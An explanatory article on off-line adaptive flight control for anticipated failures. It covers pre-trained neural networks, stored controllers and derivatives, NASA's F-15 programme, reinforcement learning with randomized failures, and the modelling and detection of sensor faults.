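# Off-line adaptive control for anticipated failures, and the limits of representative training sets

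## What is off-line adaptive control?

Off-line adaptive control prepares a controller, most often for an aircraft or a drone, to keep working after something breaks. Engineers list the failures they think possible, such as a dead sensor, a jammed rudder or the loss of part of the tail. They train the controller on those failures before flight, usually in simulation, and keep the resulting parameters fixed during flight. On-line learning, by contrast, continues to adjust the parameters in the air.

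Freezing the controller appeals to anyone who has to certify an aircraft, because the controller that flies is the one that passed the tests. But the method depends heavily on a list of failures that people wrote in advance.

### The control loop and the aircraft

Automatic flight control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's speed, attitude and rate of rotation. The controller compares these readings with the targets set by the pilot or autopilot and computes commands. Actuators, typically hydraulic or electric, carry out the commands by moving surfaces on the wings and tail. The sensors then measure the aircraft's response, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

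Control engineers call the system being controlled, here the aircraft, the plant. Nobody knows a plant exactly. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, attribute this uncertainty to changes in the environment, the complexity of the mechanisms, ageing and anomalies. Feedback compensates for much of it, because the controller measures the results and keeps correcting until the error shrinks. According to *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, ordinary linear feedback copes fairly well with changes in the plant within certain limits, but a serious failure can go well past them.

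An aircraft rotates about three axes. It rolls when one wing drops, pitches when the nose moves up or down, and yaws when the nose swings left or right. On a conventional airliner, the ailerons near the wingtips control roll, the elevators on the horizontal tail control pitch, and the rudder on the fin controls yaw. A surface can also cause rotation about another axis. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a NASA guide built around an F-15 research aircraft, lists separate numbers for the yaw that the ailerons cause and the roll that the rudder causes. Because of these secondary effects, one surface can partly stand in for another after a failure.

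Those numbers are stability and control derivatives, and most descriptions of a damaged aircraft rely on them. Take yaw. To a first approximation the turning effect on the nose is

C_n = C_nβ · β + C_nδ · δ

where β is the sideslip angle (how far the air is coming from one side) and δ is the rudder angle. C_nβ is a stability derivative: it measures how strongly the aircraft swings back into the airflow by itself, like a weathervane. C_nδ is a control derivative, the turning effect per degree of rudder. Suppose, ignoring signs, that it is 0.002. Ten degrees of rudder then gives 0.02. Tear away enough rudder to halve the derivative and the same ten degrees gives 0.01, so the controller has to command twenty. Lose part of the fin too and C_nβ also falls, which leaves the aircraft slower to straighten itself.

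### What can break

Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010), in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, sort faults by where they strike the loop.

A sensor failure corrupts the readings but does not damage the rest of the aircraft. The readings may be off by a constant amount, too small, noisy, or unrelated to what the sensor is supposed to measure. The last kind of failure occurred on the Ariane 5 rocket that exploded on 4 June 1996. A reference unit sent diagnostic data instead of flight data, and the control system could not interpret it.

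An actuator failure leaves the controller with partial or no control of a surface. In 1977 an elevator on Delta Air Lines Flight 1080 jammed at 19 degrees. The pilot had no cockpit indication of the jam but landed safely using the remaining controls. *A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* (2020) describes other failures, in which a surface floats freely after a loss of hydraulic fluid or runs away to its limit, as the lower rudder of a Boeing 747 did over Alaska in 2002.

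Structural failures change the plant. El Al Flight 1862, a Boeing 747 freighter, lost both engines from its right wing near Amsterdam in 1992. Sun (2014), in *Model and Sensor Based Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control with Online System Identification*, used a simulation of that engine separation as one of two test cases for a fault-tolerant controller. Such damage changes the derivatives, and Sun notes that tracking them in flight can detect a structural failure and even measure its size. Verhaegen and colleagues class structural damage as a component fault, a category they consider the hardest to deal with because it includes so many unanticipated situations.

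Timing matters as well as place. A fault can arrive at once, creep in as a part ages, or come and go with a loose wire. (The 2020 survey reserves "fault" for something the system can work around and "failure" for something irrecoverable. Flight-control writers often use the two interchangeably.)

The traditional defence against failures is duplication. If three sensors measure the same quantity, a majority vote can identify a faulty one, provided the other two work. Actuators are large, heavy and expensive, so duplicating them is often not an option, and aircraft do not carry a second tail in case the first is damaged. When a part without a backup fails, the controller has to use the parts that still work.

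A fault does not have to look dramatic to defeat a controller. Verhaegen and colleagues give a small example: an unstable plant, 1/(s − 1) in the usual notation, with a standard controller, 1.5 + 5/s, that tracks a moving target well. Twenty seconds in, the actuator loses half its effect, and the system goes unstable. The algebra shows why. If k is the fraction of the actuator's effect that remains, the behaviour of the loop depends on

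s² + (1.5k − 1)s + 5k = 0

and disturbances die out only while the middle coefficient is positive, which means k above two-thirds. At full effect the coefficient is +0.5. At half effect it is −0.25, and every wobble grows. Nothing in the controller has failed; it is the right controller for a plant that no longer exists.

### Trained before flight, fixed in flight

Many of the controllers engineers prepare this way are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Engineers train the network by repeatedly running examples through it and adjusting the weights to shrink the gap between its output and the desired output (or, in reinforcement learning, to raise a score for good behaviour). Once the network is trained, computing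 its output takes only arithmetic.

Mackall and colleagues distinguish pre-trained networks from on-line learning networks. A pre-trained network learns from a "teacher", a source that supplies the correct output for every example, and once trained it does not change in operation, whereas an on-line learning network does. In an appendix to the guide, Johann Schumann explains that the software for a pre-trained network uses a read-only copy of its weights in flight, while the software for an on-line network is still running a learning algorithm.

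The guide also describes on-line networks as learning without a teacher, which runs together two separate matters: whether there are right answers to learn from, and whether the learning continues in flight. Plenty of in-flight adaptation has something very like a teacher. The MIT rule, which Annaswamy and Fradkov trace to 1958, compares the plant's output with a reference output and shifts a controller parameter θ accordingly:

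dθ/dt = −k · e · ∇e

Here e is the difference between the two outputs, ∇e is how e changes with θ, and k is now a positive constant that sets the speed of learning. Whether control is off-line or on-line depends only on whether θ changes after take-off. In a pre-trained network it doesn't, so dθ/dt is zero.

This makes "adaptive" an odd word for it. Mackall and colleagues list pre-trained networks under adaptive systems, but note in their instructions for testing how long a network takes to adapt that pre-trained ones "do not adapt". Part of the explanation is that they were considering a whole flight control system. On the F-15, a pre-trained network supplied baseline derivatives and an on-line network supplied corrections to them, so the combination adapted even though the pre-trained network did not change.

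Older definitions are stricter. In 1957 Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Annaswamy and Fradkov observe that this definition implies a system with fixed parameters is not adaptive. In 1996 the control theorist George Zames proposed that a non-adaptive controller is based only on information available beforehand, while an adaptive one also uses information that arrives afterwards. By that test, a frozen network's weights are non-adaptive.

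Usage has never fully settled, though. The standard borderline case is gain scheduling, where engineers work out controller settings in advance for different speeds and altitudes, and the aircraft looks up the right ones as it flies. Karl Johan Åström's review *Adaptive Feedback Control* counts it among adaptive designs. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, list it under a separate heading from adaptive control. Åström (1989), in *Adaptive Control*, distinguishes using adaptive techniques to tune a controller or generate a gain schedule from what he calls "true adaptive control". Off-line training looks a lot like the tuning and scheduling uses, because it does adjust the controller but finishes before the flight begins.

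In a sense, the response of a frozen controller still adapts. A thermostat runs the boiler longer on a cold day without changing its rule, and a fixed network can likewise turn changed measurements into changed commands. For example, a network might be trained on both a healthy rudder and one with half its effect. If the rudder weakens in flight, the nose swings more slowly than it should for the rudder applied. The yaw-rate sensor measures this, and the network's output shifts towards a larger command while its weights stay the same.

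This only works if the failure shows up in the controller's inputs. The F-15 network was a static mapping, so its output depended only on its present inputs. Such a controller gives the same command for two failures that produce the same readings at a given instant, even if they require opposite actions. Designers can get around this by adding recent readings and commands to the inputs, or by using a network with internal memory. Either change gives the controller more information while leaving its rule fixed.

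### The alternatives

Fault-tolerant control keeps a system stable and useful after a component fails. Verhaegen and colleagues divide it into passive and active methods.

Passive methods use one controller for all conditions. The designer chooses a set F of possible faults and a set Δ of possible errors in the model, then looks for the controller with the best worst-case result over F and Δ. In the small example above, doubling both of the controller's settings would work, because halving them again gives the original loop, which was stable. A passive system needs no fault detector and little computing power, and it has fewer parts that can fail. But a controller that must tolerate everything in F usually performs worse when nothing has failed, which is nearly all the time. Designers therefore tend to keep F small and the faults in it mild.

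*A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* makes the stronger claim that no fixed controller can suppress the effects of a fault. Taken literally, this would rule out the whole passive approach, which the same survey then describes as a fixed controller made robust to predefined faults. It is more defensible to say that a fixed controller offers little assurance against faults it was not designed for.

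In active methods, a detection system uses measurements to detect and identify a fault, and a second mechanism changes the controller to suit. The simplest version switches between controllers that engineers prepared on the ground, one per fault. Verhaegen and colleagues note that this handles only a "restricted, finite class of faults". Some designs instead blend the prepared controllers, weighting each by how probable its fault looks. When the real fault lies between the prepared ones, the blend is generally not the best command and can even make the aircraft unstable. Just after a fault, there is also too little data to identify it, so the system acts on a poor guess for a while.

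The other active option is to compute a new controller, or go on learning, in flight. Verhaegen and colleagues rate on-line redesign above both passive control and switching for performance after a fault, but also as needing the most computation. Bernhardsson and Åström call the early years of adaptive flight control, in the 1950s and 1960s, the "brave period". People had an idea, built a system and flew it without analysis, and some of the flight tests ended in disaster. The MIT rule, it turned out, could make a system unstable. Theory has improved greatly since then, but a controller that redesigns itself in flight is still harder to verify than one that does not.

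Off-line training can produce either a passive or an active system. One frozen network with no fault detector is passive, though much more flexible than a pair of fixed gains. Several frozen networks with a detector that chooses between them form an active system. In both cases the learning is finished before take-off, and regulators and standards bodies have found this arrangement the easiest to address. A 2024 NASA report on the evidence needed to certify machine-learned aircraft components concentrates on static networks trained off-line. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, is helping to draft a machine-learning standard, ED-324. EUROCAE's 2025 work programme put reinforcement learning in a separate gap analysis, with a target date of June 2027.

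Every method that relies on preparation depends on F, the list of anticipated faults. In the passive calculation, a fault outside F has no effect on the result. Similarly, in training, a failure missing from the simulations affects the weights only through its resemblance to one that is included. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, therefore includes the representativeness of data among the things its approach to AI is meant to control.

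Real failures are sometimes missing from the list of anticipated ones. On United Airlines Flight 232, a failure in the hydraulic lines left a DC-10 with no working control surfaces at 37,000 feet. The crew improvised by steering with the throttles of the two wing engines, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived the crash landing at Sioux City. Controllers now exist that anticipate only total hydraulic failure and use only the engines to control the aircraft. A frozen network cannot improvise as that crew did. It produces whatever output its weights give for the incoming readings, even if they come from a failure that nobody thought to simulate, and the effect on the aircraft is then uncertain.

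## How is a controller prepared in advance for a list of failures?

Engineers have at least four ways to turn a list of failures into something a flight computer can use. They can store a controller for each failure. They can store a description of the aircraft and let the computer work out commands from it. They can train one policy, a learned rule that maps observations to commands, on failures drawn at random. Or they can train a policy that takes a description of the failure as one of its inputs. In all four cases the learning ends before take-off. The methods differ in how much the computer must still identify in flight, and in what happens if it does so late or incorrectly.

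### A stored controller for each failure

The simplest active method is to switch between prepared controllers. Engineers model the aircraft with each listed failure and tune a controller to each model. During flight, a fault detector compares the sensor readings with the predictions of a model of the healthy aircraft. It treats small differences as noise and a large, persistent difference as a sign of a fault. The pattern of that difference across the sensors points to a failure on the list, and the computer loads the controller for that failure.

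Engineers must know before flight how the aircraft behaves under every listed failure and what pattern each failure leaves in the sensor readings. The controller then only has to estimate in flight which entry on the list applies.

The small unstable plant from the previous section, 1/(s − 1), shows how this can work and how it can fail. Suppose engineers store both its original controller, 1.5 + 5/s, and the doubled version, 3 + 10/s. With k again the fraction of the actuator's effect that remains, the loop under the doubled version depends on

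s² + (3k − 1)s + 10k = 0

and is stable for any k above one-third. After a loss of half the effect, though, the switch has to come soon enough. Under the original controller each wobble doubles in size about every five and a half seconds, so a detector that takes eleven seconds hands over a disturbance four times as large. And if the actuator loses 70% of its effect, neither controller is any use, because 3 × 0.3 is still less than 1. The list needs another entry.

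Lists like this grow fast. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) train on five stuck positions for each of three surfaces on a small uncrewed aircraft, the two ailerons and the rudder. Covering one failure at a time would take fifteen controllers plus one for the healthy aircraft. If the surfaces can fail in any combination, each has six possible states, including working normally, and the total is 6³, or 216, before allowing for different speeds and altitudes. For this reason, Marquis and Farhood decided against switching between separate controllers.

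In *Reconfigurable Flight Control via Neurodynamic Programming and Universally Stable Adaptive Control*, Paul Werbos, a pioneer of neural networks at the US National Science Foundation, accepts that switching helps where a system behaves very differently in different regions. But he says some simulations of damaged aircraft rest on "highly unrealistic assumptions", including a small set of well-specified damage cases.

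### Stored derivatives and an inverted model

Engineers can instead store the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, the numbers that describe the aircraft, and have the computer calculate each command from them. A model of an aircraft normally gives the acceleration that a surface deflection will produce. Dynamic inversion, also called model inversion, solves the model in reverse to find the deflection needed for a desired acceleration.

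Pitch makes a simple example. Let q be the pitch rate and δ the elevator angle, counted so that positive values push the nose up. To a first approximation,

pitch acceleration = M_q·q + M_δ·δ

M_q is the pitch damping. It is normally negative, because the air resists the rotation. M_δ is the acceleration per degree of elevator. If the controller wants an acceleration a, it solves for the elevator angle:

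δ = (a − M_q·q) / M_δ

Substituting that angle into the model cancels everything except a. The aircraft then does what the controller commanded, as long as the two stored numbers are right.

Now suppose the elevator loses 70% of its effectiveness. The true control derivative falls to 0.3·M_δ, but the controller still divides by M_δ. The aircraft's actual acceleration is

M_q·q + 0.3·M_δ · (a − M_q·q) / M_δ = 0.3a + 0.7·M_q·q

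Only 30% of the command gets through. The controller was also supposed to cancel the natural damping, but 70% of it remains and opposes the manoeuvre.

Suppose next that the computer holds an entry for a 50% loss and uses it. The controller now divides by 0.5·M_δ and commands twice as much elevator:

M_q·q + 0.3·M_δ · (a − M_q·q) / (0.5·M_δ) = 0.6a + 0.4·M_q·q

Suppose M_q = −1 and M_δ = 5, and the nose is already rising at 5 degrees per second when the controller commands a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared. The undamaged model gives 3 degrees of elevator, which produces an acceleration of −0.5 on the damaged aircraft, so the nose's rise slows when it should speed up. The 50% entry, the nearest stored case, gives 6 degrees of elevator and an acceleration of 4, which has the right sign but is 6 short of the command. A correct entry would give 10 degrees of elevator and the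 full acceleration of 10.

Both results follow from one formula. Let r be the true effectiveness divided by the effectiveness the controller assumes. Then

actual acceleration = r·a + (1 − r)·M_q·q

The undamaged model has r = 0.3 and the 50% entry has r = 0.6. The result depends on how close r is to 1, so the entry nearest in percentage loss isn't necessarily the best. A stored entry for a 90% loss is as many percentage points from 70% as the 50% entry is, but it gives r = 0.3/0.1 = 3, which means three times the commanded acceleration and a damping term with its sign reversed. Designers therefore do better to space their entries by ratio. For one surface, six entries are enough to keep r between 0.8 and 1.25 down to a tenth of normal effectiveness. With evenly spaced percentages, the ratios between neighboring entries would be smaller than necessary for mild failures and too large for severe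 ones.

Feedback around the inversion removes part of the remaining error. Suppose the controller sets a to twice the difference between the desired and actual pitch rates, and the pilot wants 5 degrees per second. The aircraft settles at 2.3 degrees per second with the undamaged model, 3.75 with the 50% entry, and 7.5 with the 90% entry. Adding a term that accumulates the error over time can eventually close the gap in each case, but the aircraft handles badly until then. None of the stored entries can restore lost control authority, because an elevator with 30% of its effect has only 30% of its former pitching power when it reaches its stops.

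*Intelligent Control Approaches for Aircraft Applications*, by KrishnaKumar and Gundy-Burlet, describes a complete system of this kind, which NASA's Ames Research Center ran in an airliner simulator. A pre-trained network supplied the derivatives, the control law inverted the model, and an error controller corrected what remained, with help from networks that learned in flight. The designers also decided in advance what should happen when a control surface reaches its limit. If the elevators reach theirs, the rest of the pitch command goes to the ailerons, which move together instead of in opposition. If the ailerons reach their limit too, the rest of the command goes to the engines. This ordering prepares the controller for failures without a fault detector, because reaching the limit triggers the handover.

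To handle damage using only stored derivatives, an inversion controller needs the damaged aircraft's derivatives before flight and an onboard estimate of which set applies. The aircraft best known for flying with a network of stored derivatives did not handle damage this way.

### Why NASA began off-line

According to Werbos, White and Urnes simulated a wide range of random damage to an F-15 fighter, using McDonnell Douglas's detailed model of the aircraft. They counted a crash if their controller did not learn to stabilise the aircraft within two seconds. The controller cut the probability of a crash from nearly 100% to about 50%.

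Werbos reports that around 1993 Charles Jorgensen of NASA Ames organised a workshop on learning in flight and proposed to reach it in two steps. He did so because of verification and validation, the work of showing that software meets its specification and does the job intended, which was the responsibility of NASA's Dryden centre. The first step would use off-line learning and fairly conservative designs, part neural and part classical. It would save fewer aircraft than the White and Urnes approach promised, but it could start sooner and would prepare for the second step, a return to the more ambitious learning in flight.

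Even with off-line learning, the aircraft would still make estimates in flight. Step one, as Werbos describes it, would begin with a network that rapidly estimated the parameters of a linear model of the aircraft, and a standard optimisation method would turn those estimates into commands. Testers could test a finished network of this sort on as many simulated failures as they liked before anyone flew with it.

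Werbos wrote some years later, but the programme's plan fits his account. A 2003 article in NASA's magazine Tech Briefs lists three phases: a pre-trained network that stores and recalls derivatives from wind-tunnel data, a network that learns to adjust them after failures, and a control system that uses the results. In 1999 NASA flew the stored derivatives with the new control system and left the learning network for later.

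*Neural Networks for Flight Control*, Jorgensen's 1995 overview, lists two aims for the programme: control systems that cost less to develop and test, and aircraft that can accommodate major failures or damage. The pre-trained network mainly served the aim of cheaper development.

### The F-15's pre-trained network

Engineers at McDonnell Douglas stored an aircraft's aerodynamics in large tables built from wind-tunnel tests, calculations and flight data. A control law that computes its own commands needs those numbers on board, but the computers of the time had little memory. Peterson, Bond and colleagues (1995), in *Using Neural Networks for Aerodynamic Parameter Modeling*, proposed replacing the tables with neural networks. Their networks took up 103 kilobytes, compared with 5.3 megabytes for the tables, and could run 80 times a second.

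Peterson and colleagues built the training set by reading the tables at regular intervals. The pitching-moment network had six inputs, so ten values of each gave a million training examples. They judged the result by its largest error rather than its average, since the aircraft might fly anywhere in the range. They also found that they had to train on the derivatives themselves, not only on the forces and moments from which the derivatives come, because the control law uses the derivatives, and a curve can pass very close to every point and still have the wrong slope. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(100x) to a curve changes its height by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by as much as 1.

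The network that flew on NASA's modified F-15 had eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip, and the positions of four sets of control surfaces. The sample specification in Mackall and colleagues calls for 34 training sets, each with three to five of those inputs and between about 500 and 100,000 records. It allows a maximum error of 15% in any derivative and an average below 5%. It also requires the software to limit each input to the trained range before passing it to the network. Mach numbers above 1.6 become 1.6, and sideslip beyond 10 degrees becomes 10. Angle of attack is capped at 20 degrees, or at 14 when the aircraft is both fast and low. These limits prevent the network from extrapolating, but they don't make its output correct. At 30 degrees angle of attack, for example, the controller gets the derivatives for 20 degrees.

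None of the network's eight inputs described damage. The network held the derivatives of an intact F-15 and would have kept supplying them with part of the tail missing, like a controller in the pitch example that always uses the undamaged entry. Before flight, engineers needed to know only how the healthy aircraft behaved at every speed, height and attitude in the range. Later F-15 flights added in-flight estimation and learning to account for failures.

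The control law was not a plain inversion either. Its name was SOFFT, for stochastic optimal feedforward and feedback technology. It took the network's derivatives as a linear model of the aircraft and, ten times a second, solved an equation for the feedback gains that best balanced tracking error against control effort. The gains changed all the time in flight while the network's weights never did. (The second generation of the programme planned a dynamic inversion controller with derivatives from the same source, according to NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002), a fact sheet.)

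Testing was fairly conventional because the weights were frozen, so testers could work out the expected output for any input and compare it with the actual output. For ground tests, the sample specification required acceptable handling with three important derivatives raised by 100% or cut by 50%, errors about as large as those in the pitch example. It also required checking the network against points it had not trained on.

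The sample data that Mackall and colleagues print show the limits of that check. One coefficient has a training value of 0.000371 at 2 degrees of sideslip and 0.00093 at 5 degrees. At the test point, halfway between them at 3.5 degrees, the "correct" value is their average, 0.00065. The other test values nearby follow the same pattern. A test like this can only check that the network reproduces the table, so it would miss any errors in how the table describes the aircraft.

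Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed the mismatch until after the 1999 flights.

Those flights began with the network's outputs going only to the recording instruments. Later the network supplied the control law, and the pilot could switch back to the conventional system. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights, the last on 23 April, and quoted NASA as saying that the system worked extremely well but "in the pitch mode it overshot a bit". Williams attributes the degraded pitch handling to errors in the stored derivatives. For one of them, the pitching moment per degree of angle of attack, estimates from later flights differed from the stored value by more than 50%.

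According to the Tech Briefs article, the 1999 tests obtained level-one handling, the best of the standard grades. Williams analyzed a later flight with the same network and predicted level two in pitch. Either way, the aircraft was safe to fly, and the feedback had compensated for a large error in the stored model. The flights are good evidence that a frozen network can supply a control law in real time, but they provide no evidence about damage, which the network did not represent.

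### One policy trained on random failures

Werbos thought engineers could get much more out of off-line training. He wanted them to build what he called a metamodel, a simulation able to produce both normal faults and "unanticipated" ones, and to train a controller on it intensively before any test flight. With a good enough metamodel, he was not sure that learning in flight would add much. (The quotation marks are his, and deserved: a fault that someone has programmed into a simulator is no longer unanticipated.)

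Reinforcement learning now does something close to this. Nobody supplies the correct command for each situation. The policy tries commands in simulation, collects a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the total. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, give the usual objective as the expected sum of rewards r_t over a flight, with later ones discounted by a factor γ. To prepare a policy for a list of failures, engineers add a second average, over the failures:

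maximise over θ: E_λ~p [ E [ Σ γᵗ·r_t ] ]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights and λ for one failure, drawn at random from a distribution p. This distribution represents the list of failures and sets how much each one counts, so a rare failure contributes little to the score.

Domain randomization means training one policy on many randomly varied versions of the plant. In Marquis and Farhood's training runs, some simulated flights have no failure, while in others a control surface is stuck from the start or sticks at a random moment. The wind comes from a random direction with gusts, the sensors are noisy, the commands arrive slightly late, and the aerodynamic coefficients vary within set bounds. The algorithm collects flights from many simulators running in parallel, updates the policy and repeats.

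Much of the preparation is deciding what counts as success. Marquis and Farhood reward the policy most for keeping the aircraft near its path, less for the right attitude and least for the right rotation rates. They penalise commands that change abruptly or come close to the surfaces' limits. They score the aircraft on following the path, not on reaching each point on time, because a damaged aircraft may have to fly faster or slower to stay stable. They leave out surfaces stuck beyond half their travel, because there is no point in training on failures from which no policy can recover. If one aileron jams hard over, for example, the other may have to oppose it constantly, with too little movement left to deal with the wind.

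A controller can also be prepared for just one failure. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy to keep a four-propeller drone hovering after it loses a propeller.

This method requires a simulator that can reproduce each failure, a range and frequency for each, and a reward. Engineers do not have to design a response for every case. In flight, the policy turns readings into commands without an explicit estimate of what has failed.

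If two failures produce the same readings but need different commands, the controller has to compromise between them. When training penalises the square of the error in the command, the best single command is the average of the two, weighted by how often each failure comes up. In Marquis and Farhood's simulations, aileron failures come up twice as often as rudder failures because an aircraft has two ailerons. If an aileron failure called for 3 degrees one way and a rudder failure for 6 degrees the other way, the average would be ⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 6 = 0, so the policy would command 0 degrees, which is wrong for both failures.

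A similar conflict can arise in training even when the readings differ. Training on any of the failures adjusts the same weights, and Marquis and Farhood point out that flights with different failures can push those weights in opposite directions. The resulting policy may be overcautious, or may fit the most common failures well and the rest poorly.

### Policies that receive or infer the fault

One remedy is to include a description of the failure in the policy's input. Marquis and Farhood describe the aircraft's condition with six numbers, two for each of the three control surfaces. In each pair, one number is 0 or 1 and indicates whether the surface is stuck, and the other gives the position where it stuck, as a fraction of full travel.

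The simplest way to use these numbers is to append them to the policy's other 34 inputs. Marquis and Farhood compare this with a design in which a second, smaller network, a hypernetwork, takes the six numbers and modifies the main network's internal calculations. In one version it rescales and shifts the sum inside each unit:

output = tanh(scale × sum + shift)

A unit whose sum is 0.5 outputs 0.46 when the scale is 1 and the shift is 0. If the rudder sticks and the hypernetwork sets the scale to 1.2 and the shift to 0.1, the same unit outputs 0.60. Small changes like this across 128 units can together change how the aircraft flies. In simulation, the modified policies tracked better, most clearly when the rudder fluttered.

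Neither network's weights change after training. The same six numbers always produce the same scales and shifts, so the method resembles gain scheduling, except that the adjustments depend on the failure instead of speed and altitude. It also avoids the 216 separate controllers because one function covers every combination of the six numbers, although good results aren't guaranteed for combinations left out of training. The rescaling version needs about 32,000 arithmetic operations per command, 25 times a second, which is under a thousandth of what a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi can manage.

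Marquis and Farhood assume that the six numbers that describe the failure come from sensors on the control surfaces, which allow easy comparison of the commanded and actual positions. They note that an estimator could instead infer the numbers from the aircraft's recent motion and commands. Researchers often call such an inferred description a context. They commonly train the policy first with the true description, which the simulator always has, and then train a second network to reproduce that description from a short history of readings and commands. Before flight, engineers need everything that random training needs, plus a description that captures the differences between failures, which the aircraft then estimates in flight.

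The pitch example shows what such an estimator has to work with. If k is the fraction of elevator effectiveness that remains, then

k = (pitch acceleration − M_q·q) / (M_δ·δ)

Every quantity on the right is measurable or stored, so in principle k can be calculated from one instant of flight, but because δ is in the denominator, the error in k grows as the elevator deflection shrinks. With M_δ = 5 and an error of 1 degree per second squared in the measured acceleration, 4 degrees of elevator gives k to within 0.05. With 0.2 degrees of elevator, the error in k is 1, which is the whole range from a healthy surface to a useless one. Smooth level flight therefore provides almost no evidence about the elevator's condition until something moves the elevator. For their later F-15 flights, NASA's engineers used a 15-second automatic manoeuvre that moved the surfaces at separate frequencies so that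 an estimator could distinguish their effects.

A network with internal memory can infer hidden conditions itself, without a separate description of them. For a problem with hidden conditions, the ideal summary of the past is a belief, which gives a probability for each possibility, perhaps 80% that a gust pushed the nose and 20% that the rudder has stuck. Lu and colleagues warn that although a network's memory can also summarise the past, nothing in the training ensures that this summary amounts to calibrated probabilities.

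The fault estimate can also stay outside the policy altogether. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, combines a fault estimator with a learned controller for a simulated quadcopter. The estimator runs a model of the drone alongside the real one. At every step it compares the measured outputs y with the model's outputs ŷ and corrects its fault estimate f̂ in proportion to the difference:

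new f̂ = f̂ + L·(y − ŷ)

L is a fixed matrix that the designer chooses before flight. The computer subtracts the estimated sensor fault from the readings before they reach the controller, and subtracts the estimated actuator fault from the commands before they reach the motors. If the estimates are good, the controller is in effect flying a drone without faults.

Wafi trained the policy without faults, on yaw alone, and then applied it to roll and pitch as well. The knowledge about failures is in the estimator, which uses a model of the drone and an assumption about where faults can enter it. During flight, the estimator only has to estimate the size of the faults.

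Wafi proves a limit on the estimation error. After n steps it is at most

C·ρⁿ·(initial error) + C·d / (1 − ρ)

where C and ρ are constants of the estimator, ρ is less than 1, and d is the most the fault can change in one step. A constant fault has d = 0, so the error dies away. A drifting fault leaves a permanent lag: with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, up to ten steps' worth of drift.

The assumption that faults drift slowly suits a sensor whose bias gradually increases. A weakened motor is harder, because the method treats the missing force as something added to the command. If a motor delivers a fraction k of the commanded force, the "added" fault is (k − 1) times the command. The fault therefore jumps whenever the command does, and the assumption holds only for gentle flying. Once the estimate settles, subtracting it amounts to dividing the intended command by k, as the correct stored entry would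 in the pitch example. At half effectiveness, the command doubles. If the motor has stopped, k = 0 and no command can produce the intended force.

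## How are sensor failures and damage represented in training?

Preparing a controller for a failure usually means simulating the failure, which requires describing it numerically. Engineers have good equations for single sensor faults, but their models of damage are rougher, and what those models omit can determine which responses the controller is able to learn.

### Sensor faults as equations

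Engineers commonly write a sensor reading x as a sum:

x(t) = s(t) + n(t) + f(t)

Here s is the true value, n is ordinary noise and f is the fault, which is zero until some time t₀. The common types of fault differ in what the sensor outputs after t₀.

| Fault | Reading after t₀ | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x = s + n + b | the size of b |
| Drift | x = s + n + A·(t − t₀)/T, levelling off at an error of A after T seconds | A and T |
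| Frozen value | x = x(t₀) | the moment it freezes |
| Added noise | x = s + n + w | the spread of the random term w |
| Dropout | x = 0, or no value at all | how often and for how long |

A frozen sensor is hard to notice in steady flight, because its last value stays nearly right until the aircraft manoeuvres. When a sensor drops out, designers have to decide what the controller receives in place of the missing reading. Zero is a risky choice for a yaw-rate sensor, since a working one also reads zero in straight flight.

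### Predicting one sensor from the others

An aircraft's motions are linked, so each sensor's reading can be partly checked against the others. A network can learn to predict the yaw rate from the sideways acceleration and the commands to the rudder and ailerons. In flight, the computer compares this prediction with the yaw-rate sensor's reading. If the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold, the computer declares the sensor failed and sends the prediction to the controller instead.

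In the doctoral thesis *Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2015), Saed Hussain built a scheme like this for the three gyroscopes that measure pitch, roll and yaw rate. Hussain recorded six flights of a Cessna 172 in the X-Plane flight simulator, all in smooth air, then trained the networks off-line on one flight and kept the other five for testing. The networks were very small, with two neurons for yaw, four for roll and six for pitch.

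To stop a single noisy sample from setting off the alarm, Hussain averaged the squared differences over the last five samples, taken one second apart, and multiplied by 40:

D = (40/5) · Σ (x − x̂)²

where x̂ is the prediction. The alarm went off when D passed 0.2 for yaw or 0.8 for pitch and roll.

X-Plane can't simulate sensor faults, so Hussain added them to the recordings afterwards. One fault was a constant output that ignored the aircraft's motion. The others were errors of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second that appeared at once or built up over one or four seconds. Applying the seven faults to three sensors on five flights gave 105 tests, and the scheme detected the fault in 104. Large sudden errors in yaw set off the alarm on the first sample, while small errors in roll that built up slowly took seven seconds to detect.

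The one fault the scheme missed was a small sudden error in roll, probably because an error that small barely raises D above the threshold of 0.8. Hussain scaled the rates so that 10 degrees per second counts as 1. An error of 1.5 degrees per second is then 0.15, and each sample adds 8 × 0.15² = 0.18 to D. D reaches 0.9 at the fifth sample, four seconds after the first. Three of the four small sudden roll errors that the scheme caught took exactly four seconds to detect. D stops growing after the fifth sample because the average covers only five. If the prediction is off by just 0.09 degrees per second in the same direction as the fault throughout those five samples, D never reaches 0.8.

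By the same calculation, a steady error below about 1.4 degrees per second in pitch or roll would go unnoticed even if the prediction were perfect. An autopilot that tracked its bank angle by adding up roll-rate readings with such an error could be off by as much as about 84 degrees after a minute, unless another instrument corrected it.

Hussain could not lower the threshold because the predictions weren't accurate enough. The pitch network predicted the timing of the aircraft's oscillations correctly but not their size. Sampling ten times as often didn't help, and neither did new training data. Hussain concluded that the network's three inputs (two accelerations and the elevator command) didn't contain enough information, and set the threshold high enough to tolerate the error.

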